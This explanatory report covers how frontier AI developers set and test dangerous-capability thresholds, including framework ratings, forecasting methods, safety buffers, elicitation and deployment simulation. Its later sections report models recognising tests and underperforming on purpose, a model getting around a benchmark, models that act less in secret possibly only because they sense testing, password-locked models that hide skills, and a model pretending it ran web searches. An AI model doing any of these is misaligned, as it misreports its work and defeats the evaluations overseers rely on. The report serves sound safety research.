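Other companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's lower level requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A lasting doubling in the rate of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's second test, and Google could decide either way on whether it met its own.

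### How one group rated the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from practice in older high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two others checked all the scores for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

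The group on analysing risks covers thresholds and how companies justify them.

| Company | Overall score | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
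| **Median** | **18%** | **17%** |
| **Best score on every criterion combined** | **54%** | **39%** |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every point. It would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median, so much of the shortfall isn't due to missing science. But it would score only 39 per cent on analysing risks, the lowest of the four groups. Every real company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many wrote "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

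The scores have several limits. Stelling and colleagues rated documents, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly. They also checked whether a framework has thresholds, but not whether the thresholds are in the right place, so a company could score well with a threshold that no model would ever reach. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework, as the paper discloses. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. Another rating, by AI Lab Watch, gave Meta only 5 per cent, because it looked at more than the frameworks.

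Vague wording may soon have legal consequences. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

### What would make a threshold testable

A developer could replace most of the vague words before training begins. For example, "many hardened real-world critical systems" could become at least 10 out of 50 products that hospitals, banks and power companies use. An outside body would choose the products, install every update, apply the makers' recommended security settings and keep the list secret until the test. The developer would set the model's budget and define what counts as human help beforehand, and a specialist would confirm each success. Each flaw would have to be previously unreported, and the testers would then report it to the product's maker.

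A test with too few products can miss a dangerous model. Suppose a model can break into a fifth of all such products, and each result is independent. In a test of ten products, it would fail on all of them about 11 per cent of the time and look harmless. In a test of fifty, it would succeed on three or fewer only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The developer could therefore count ten or more successes out of fifty as crossing the threshold and three or fewer as staying below it.

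The developer would also have to decide beforehand what four to nine successes mean, because the same model would score in that range about 44 per cent of the time. This range is a small version of Karnofsky's grey zone, and better wording can't remove it. But the developer can promise, for instance, to treat a model that scores there as over the threshold until a second test with new products shows otherwise.

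Stelling and colleagues want each capability threshold paired with an equally measurable requirement for the safeguards. For example, if the model breaks into ten products, specialists who spend a set number of hours trying to bypass the safeguards must fail to get the same help from it. If they succeed, the developer pauses. Without the safeguard requirement, a company could measure a model's hacking ability precisely and then declare its filters "sufficient".

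Anthropic found that the best tests keep changing. A developer can still set the claim and the decision rule in advance, while the outside body replaces the products each year. If the developer later thinks that 10 out of 50 was the wrong number, it can publish its reasons and change the number for the next model, but not for one that has just exceeded it.

Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold still couldn't be handled this way, because nobody can list in advance the "novel strategies" a model might invent. Somebody has to look at what the model did and decide whether it was new. A company could give that decision to a panel of security specialists who don't know which attacks came from the model and which from human experts. It could also announce before the test who will sit on the panel and how many must agree.

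## Can a model's capabilities be predicted before training?

A developer with a clearly worded limit must still judge, before training, whether the planned model is likely to exceed it. Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a planned model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting a particular skill. In 2026, for example, models' hacking skills grew faster than the measured trends had suggested.

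### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. The loss is a number for how badly it does this on average. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and computation, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give its usual form:

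L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant e is the error that remains at any scale, since text can't be predicted perfectly. To find the constants, a developer trains several small models, measures their losses and picks the values that fit best. It then enters the N and D of the large model it wants to build into the formula to predict its loss.

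A shorter version uses only the total computation C: L(C) = c/C^γ + h. Suppose h is 1.5, γ is 0.15, and a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has a loss of 2.00 (all invented numbers). Each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the part of the loss above 1.5 by about 29 per cent, so the loss is about 1.85 at 10²⁵ operations and 1.75 at 10²⁶.

Neither formula includes a measure of hacking ability. To set a capability limit with either one, the developer also needs to know how a fall in loss affects the skill it is worried about.

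### Why a skill can seem to appear suddenly

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, every step has to succeed, and the model is equally reliable at each.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

From the weakest model to the strongest, the error rate on each step falls steadily, but the success rate on the whole attack rises from almost zero to more than half. Testers who gave the weakest model 20 attempts would probably see no successes.

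Researchers have disagreed about whether some abilities are "emergent", meaning that they appear suddenly as models get larger. Wei and colleagues (2022) found tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones did well. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that such jumps often come from the way researchers score the task. Gradual progress looks like a jump if a model gets credit only for a perfect answer, and the jump may disappear if researchers give partial credit.

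*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that better scoring removes some of the sudden jumps in measured capability, but not all of them. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) discusses the related problem that accuracy may stay at chance until the loss has fallen to a certain level. Until then, a developer has no upward trend in accuracy to extrapolate.

A limit on cyberattack capability has to be about complete attacks, because only those do the full damage, but scoring partial progress can give an earlier warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for instance, counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes in a simulated attack on a company network.

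Performance also often changes irregularly with scale. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Small changes in method also affected the pattern. On one set of common-sense questions, performance improved smoothly in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same body of text.

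Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that loss predicted this average, but left predicting performance on individual tasks to future work. The finding is therefore little help to a developer whose limit concerns one skill.

### Forecasting from existing models

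To avoid the cost of training a series of small models, Ruan and colleagues used about 100 existing ones. Across 77 models, a single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the differences in scores on standard tests. Two more measures, roughly reasoning and programming, brought this to about 97 per cent. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these measures to harder skills. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they closely predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

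This is good evidence that complex skills are related to simpler ones, but the method needs the model's scores on the simpler tests. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, point out that nobody has those scores for a new family of models until at least one member exists. To forecast without those scores, they tried six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and checking it against newer ones. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

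| Method | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the test score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through ratings based on users' votes | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a measure of general ability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date was the best predictor, probably because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. But a forecast based on date predicts the capabilities of the best model anyone will have by then, while a developer wants to know about its own model. The developer could forecast from its own computing budget instead, but forecasts from computation were less accurate.

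Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts for January 2026. They expected agents to solve 55 per cent of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, with simple tools and 66 per cent with the best available ones. By April, Mythos Preview was close to the maximum score. This isn't a strict test because April is three months after the forecast date, but they had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had not included the gains from letting a model work longer on each problem.

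Work from 2026 has improved the methods, but the main difficulties remain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar pretraining can end up with very different abilities because of later training. It therefore estimates an upper boundary on the abilities that a given amount of pretraining can lead to, which is also the more useful figure for setting a safety limit.

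*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained on the same data have much the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. If a developer removes accounts of cyberattacks from a large model's training data, as in the earlier worked example, this evidence no longer supports forecasts from small models trained on the unfiltered data. The developer would first have to filter the small models' training data in the same way.

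Forecasts improve once training has begun. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) predicted accuracy after 18 times more computation with roughly half the error of other methods. A developer that waited for such a forecast would have used about 6 per cent of its planned computation and could still cancel the rest of the run.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked inside very small models for signs that they were about to learn to repeat a sequence seen earlier in the text. In every model examined, a simpler internal mechanism became active one checkpoint (a copy saved during training) before the skill improved sharply. A developer could use a similar signal to pause training before a hacking skill appeared, but would first have to find the mechanism that comes before hacking, which is far more complicated than copying.

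Asking existing AI models for the forecast doesn't help yet. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested language models that saw part of a training run. Across different sources of data, they did no better than assuming that the latest result would not change. When progress had stopped, GPT-5.6 Sol still predicted an improvement in 81 per cent of its answers.

### How fast hacking skill has grown

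Because these skills are so hard to predict from a model's design, many forecasters extend a trend over time instead. The best-known trend uses the time horizon. Testers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. It is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but it always solved about a third of the tasks near that length and never solved another third.

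| Source | Kind of task | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| METR, original estimate | Mostly software, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | about 3.6 months |

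The Lyptus figures come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The latest METR figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). AISI's February figure uses a stricter standard of 80 per cent success, so the horizons aren't comparable, though the doubling times roughly are.

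The forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. Over one year, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies task length by 2.8, one of 4.7 months by 5.9, and one of 3.6 months by about 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the February trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and warns that its curve is not a prediction and can't show when models will reach a particular threshold.

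In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and drew a trend line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend.

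Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model can build a working attack from a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, because companies had also begun spending far more on looking for them. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software. A forecast of overall cyber ability could therefore have been roughly right about building attacks but badly wrong about finding flaws.

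### How wide a safety buffer has to be

A developer can allow for forecasting errors by stopping at a level below the one it considers dangerous, which leaves a safety buffer. Google's alert thresholds are one example.

Suppose a developer tests its latest model today and will finish the next one in six months. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, normal progress over that period multiplies the length of tasks a model can complete by 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the new model is also seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview was, task length grows by another factor of 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.8. The new model would then complete tasks about 12 times as long as the current model can.

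Suppose the developer considers a horizon of 40 hours (an invented figure) on hacking tasks dangerous. The table shows where the developer would have to stop, depending on how large a surprise it wants to be ready for.

| Surprise allowed for | Highest safe forecast for the new model | Highest safe result for today's model | Total buffer from today's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 12.6 hours | 3.2 times |
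| 3 months | 22 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.7 times |
| 7 months | 10 hours | 3.3 hours | 12 times |
| 13 months | 3.3 hours | 1 hour | 39 times |

To prepare for another model like Mythos Preview, the developer would have to cancel the new model if its current one could already do tasks longer than about three hours. Using the top of Epoch AI's range would lower that limit to one hour.

These calculations combine METR's measure of task length, mostly in software, with Epoch AI's measure of months on its own index. Epoch AI's trend also came from an earlier period, when progress may have been slower. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a seven-month surprise multiplies task length by only 2.8. The table therefore gives a rough size for the buffer, and a developer would have to redo it with its own cyber tests.

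The score may also understate what today's model can do. METR (2026) reported in January that the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate, and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Allowing for a further 2.3-fold error would widen the buffer from twelvefold to about 28-fold.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. This shift mostly cancels out if the developer uses the same human times to set its danger level.

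Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark horizons are far too long. Naam puts the best models' benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours for 80 per cent success, compared with about 12 minutes for real research work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. If there were a similar gap for hacking, the developer could set its danger level much higher on the benchmark. The developer would still need a buffer, because models could get ahead of the trend by just as many months.

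A very wide buffer may also protect less than it seems to. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that lowered its stopping point from 30 minutes to 3 would gain very little warning.

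Finally, progress may speed up while the developer is building the model. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the pace doubled again at the start of the six months, normal progress would multiply task length by about 10 instead of 3.2. This would use up most of the twelvefold buffer even if the new model were exactly on trend.

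A twelvefold buffer means stopping about 13 months before the trend reaches the danger level and giving up models that would probably have been safe.

More frequent tests would allow a smaller buffer. Normal progress multiplies task length by only about 1.2 in a month, so a developer that tests saved copies every month can notice a surprise while it is still small. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a full set of tests, so monthly testing would be demanding but possible. It wouldn't help a developer decide whether to start training.

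### Forecasts that outsiders can score

To show how well they can forecast capabilities, developers would have to publish forecasts before training and let someone else score them afterward. Debate about these buffers could continue for years without answering that question.

Forecasts can be hard to compare when the test changes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revises a January forecast that the best time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. By March, after one new model, Cotra thought this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, METR found that public models reached up to 27 hours, close to the first forecast. But METR had switched to new, harder tasks because the old ones could no longer measure the best models, so nobody can say for certain which forecast was better.

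A useful forecast would name the tests, the tools and the budget for each attempt, and would give a range as well as a single number. An outside body would keep some test tasks unused until the model was finished. Developers would probably object, as Anthropic did over METR's evidence, that publishing their training plans could help competitors. They could instead give the forecast to the outside body in a sealed file, which it would open after release.

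The outside body could then check whether the ranges were as reliable as the developer claimed. If a developer gives 90 per cent ranges for 20 models, about two results should fall outside them. Six or more would fall outside by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, so that many would show that the developer was overconfident. Twenty tests on one model wouldn't be enough, since a model that is unexpectedly good at one hacking test will probably be good at the others too. No company trains 20 frontier models in a year, so developers would have to pool their records or include smaller models.

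The scorer should also compare each forecast with two simple predictions, one that the new model will be no better than the last and one that it will be exactly on trend. If developers' forecasts aren't more accurate than these, they add nothing to a safety case. If they are, developers could use the size of their past errors to decide how wide the buffer needs to be, instead of guessing from Mythos Preview.

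## Can tests before release find everything a model can do?

Once a model exists, testers can give it tasks instead of forecasting what it can do. Completing a task proves that the model has the skill, but a model that fails may still have the skill if the test was weak. An inability argument relies on failures, so its strength depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

### What a run of failures shows

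Suppose a model fails a hacking task 30 times in a row. Medical researchers have the same problem when a new treatment harms none of its first patients, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, explain how to handle it. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate still compatible with the failures is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

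p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 failures, p is 9.5 per cent. The shortcut, three divided by the number of attempts, gives 10 per cent. A model that fails all 30 attempts might therefore still succeed almost one time in ten.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 30 test attempts all fail | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
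|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 74% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 10% | 63% |

A model with a 1 per cent success rate would probably fail all 30 test attempts, but would probably succeed at least once for an attacker who tried 100 times. That many attempts need not be expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports an average cost of about $10 for a long hacking run. A hundred such runs would cost about $1,000, the whole budget of the data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' template.

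The calculation assumes that failures are partly due to chance. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that every attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, whatever the target, or that attempts always succeed against one target in 100 and never against the other 99. In the second case, trying 100 times to break into one particular hospital is no better than trying once. An attacker who doesn't care which hospital they break into can try others.

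Testers can learn more from failures by measuring how close the model came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to each of many requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The probability was usually tiny, but the highest probability in a set of requests rose in a regular way as the set got larger.

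In an invented example, the most effective of 100 requests works one time in 10⁸, and the most effective of 1,000 works one time in 10⁴, so the exponent halves. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in requests, the most effective of 10,000 works one time in 100, and the most effective of 100,000 works one time in ten. A developer that tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen none of them work.

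When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that real users send the same kinds of requests as the testers and don't adapt when a request fails, but hackers do adapt. A long attack also has no single answer whose probability a tester could calculate, so testers would have to run the whole attack many times.

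These statistics account only for the number of attempts. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If a hacking test uses a broken tool, even 30,000 failed attempts are almost no evidence that the model can't hack.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolding

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what a determined user could later get it to do.

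Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much difference this work can make. They reviewed published methods for improving a finished model, including better prompts, new tools and ways of choosing among several answers. For each method, they estimated how many times more training computation would have given the same improvement. The estimate was more than 5 for most methods and more than 20 for some.

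One of their examples is Toolformer, a fairly small model that researchers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1 per cent of the computation used in its original training. Including a few solved examples in the prompt, which needs no extra training, improved results on one set of language tests as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training computation would have.

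Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each estimate also applies to a particular kind of task, so a gain of 20 doesn't mean a model is better at everything. But the low cost matters for release decisions, because many people who could never train a frontier model can afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended a safety buffer.

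*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the examples of one common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

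METR (2024) found a much smaller gap. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or researching a question on the web. Straight after pretraining, the model completed about 5 per cent of them. After OpenAI's further training, it completed 30 per cent with similarly simple tools. METR then worked hard to raise the score. In its most elaborate setup, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model chose the best. This raised the score to 38 per cent, an increase too small to be statistically significant.

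The two results are compatible if the gap depends mainly on how good the first test was. METR started with a scaffold that worked reasonably well and a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and use tools. The same model did noticeably worse in two popular open-source scaffolds than in METR's simplest one. A tester who had used only the open-source scaffolds would have underestimated the model.

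METR also published guidelines for avoiding such mistakes, which advise testers to find out why each run failed. Some failures are "spurious", meaning a small fix would remove them. For instance, the model may have refused to help, or a program may have crashed. Testers should fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Other failures, such as bad reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. These count as real failures, as long as the testers have tried hard to overcome similar ones on practice tasks.

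At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to find one. METR had not yet tested whether failures divide so neatly. Still, the guidelines make it harder for a developer to present a refusal or a software bug as evidence that its model is harmless.

### Training the model to succeed

Testers can go further and train the model on the kind of task they are worried about. To test how well this works, researchers need a model with a hidden skill they already know about.

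In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the models' full skill without using the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

On tasks that required a long answer, training on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also bring back skills on other kinds, even those the researchers had locked with a different password.

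When the locked model learned from a weaker model's examples, it did better than that model but didn't reach its own full ability. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning could usually recover most of the skill.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tried a stronger way of locking models. Good prompts still brought out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but only further training brought it out on a programming task. A developer that tests with prompts alone could therefore miss a skill that somebody with a stolen copy could recover through further training.

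Hacking partly suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether a break-in worked, so testers can reward successes without having an expert demonstrate each attack. But this only works if the model sometimes succeeds. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can write training examples of attacks that nobody has discovered. Further training is therefore a good check for known kinds of attack but a much weaker one for new kinds, which were also a weakness of Goemans and colleagues' template.

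The password-locked models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and the researchers had hidden the skills themselves. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about a skill that a far larger model acquired in some other way.

### How long the model may work

In METR's 2024 tests, agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task. By 2026, hacking agents were still improving at 50 million tokens.

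In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. A model could summarize the older part of its working record when the record grew too long, and it could submit another answer after a wrong one. Ten of the models attempted 71 short hacking challenges, five times each, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The test for "still improving" was lenient, requiring a gain of only one percentage point for each tenfold increase in budget.

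The extra computing made little difference on some other kinds of task. This table shows the average gain when McFadyen and colleagues raised the computing from the top of the usual range to their own limit.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
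| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The software tests gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench gained almost nothing even though its budget rose more than 600-fold.

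Extra computing seems to help most when a model can tell whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points if it learned which answers were wrong, but by only 9 if it didn't. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, so a hacking test that withholds this information may underestimate the danger. AISI's hacking tests gave the model this information.

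AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthens the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, from about 2 hours to 14. The upper figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in that set takes a person 12 hours. But if the difference is even roughly sevenfold, a developer that had measured its current model with the smaller budget would have a safety buffer of less than twofold, rather than the twelvefold buffer calculated earlier.

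The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget, because newer models make better use of a large one. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the most worrying. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

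Testers can't solve the problem just by choosing a very large budget. In AISI's March results, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. If this continued, an attacker with 200 million tokens would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. If a score is still rising when a test ends, it shows only the minimum the model can do. The same $1,000 will also buy more attempts as prices fall, even if the model stays the same.

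### Old tests and short visits

A test stops being useful when models can solve nearly all of its tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking challenges, even with the smaller budget, so AISI could tell that they were very capable but not how capable. If the danger level is above what the hardest task requires, even a perfect score can't show whether a model has reached it.

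The test answers may also have been in the model's training data. This can make the model look more capable than it is, which is usually the safer mistake before a release. But a company can also use this possibility as an excuse to dismiss an alarming score. METR's guidelines therefore call for specific evidence that the model memorised a task, such as long passages copied from a published solution, before testers discard a high score.

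Outside testers are also short of time. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its recommended elicitation within a month, but it had about ten days to test OpenAI's 2024 model o1. The model's scores rose considerably after small changes to the scaffold, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR couldn't confidently estimate the model's maximum capabilities.

Access matters as much as time. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for developers, recommends giving outside testers at least a version of the model without trained refusals or added filters. Testers who get only the public version may be measuring its safeguards, which is worth doing but can't support a claim that the model would be harmless without them.

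People who learn about AI from academic papers get an even more outdated picture. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers that tested language models and found that the typical paper used a model well behind the best one available at the time. Only about a fifth of papers on reasoning models stated whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. When a policymaker reads that AI can't do something, the researchers may have tested a weak model with reasoning turned off.

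The second *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a wider problem called the "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release often fail to predict what happens in the real world (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some benchmarks don't measure the skill they claim to measure. Others measure it well, but people then use the model in ways the testers hadn't imagined. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer, which raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points but hardly changed their benchmark scores. The errors included unsafe medical advice.

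The evaluation gap can therefore remain even if testers bring out everything a model can do on their tasks, because they might have chosen the wrong tasks.

### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, and that this could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well leading models recognise tests, describes two ways this can distort a test result. A model may cheat, which can make it look more capable than it is. It may also underperform on purpose, in which case a low score is not evidence that it lacks the capability.

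*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives an example of the first kind. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had got around BrowseComp, a test of web research. It used the same reasoning ability that the test's designers wanted to measure. The score was no longer a fair measure of web research, although the incident was evidence of considerable skill.

Recognising a test doesn't always spoil the result. A model that knows it is in a hacking competition and tries its best still shows testers how skilled it is. The problem is worse for tests of behaviour, where testers want to know what a model does when it thinks the situation is real. In one such test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned in about 9 per cent of transcripts that it might be in an evaluation. It may have recognised the test in other transcripts without saying so.

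OpenAI found a related problem when it trained models not to scheme. The models acted in secret less often afterward, but they had also become more aware of their situation. They may therefore have improved partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can make tests less artificial by using real conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. An AI grader checked the reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. The researchers used the share of bad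 replies to forecast the rate after release, then ran the same check on real conversations once the model was released.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For this content, the new method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect.

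For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, mainly because many of them did. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

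The simulation largely solved the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of ordinary test transcripts as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real ones.

Work with tools is harder to replay because an unreleased model acting on live systems could do real damage. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When the second model had enough information about the original session, another model did no better than chance at telling which session was real. A developer could use this method before letting a new model work inside the company.

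Deployment simulation is much less useful for rare attacks. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Jones and colleagues estimate that leading models receive billions of requests a day. At one billion requests, such a failure would happen about 100 times a day.

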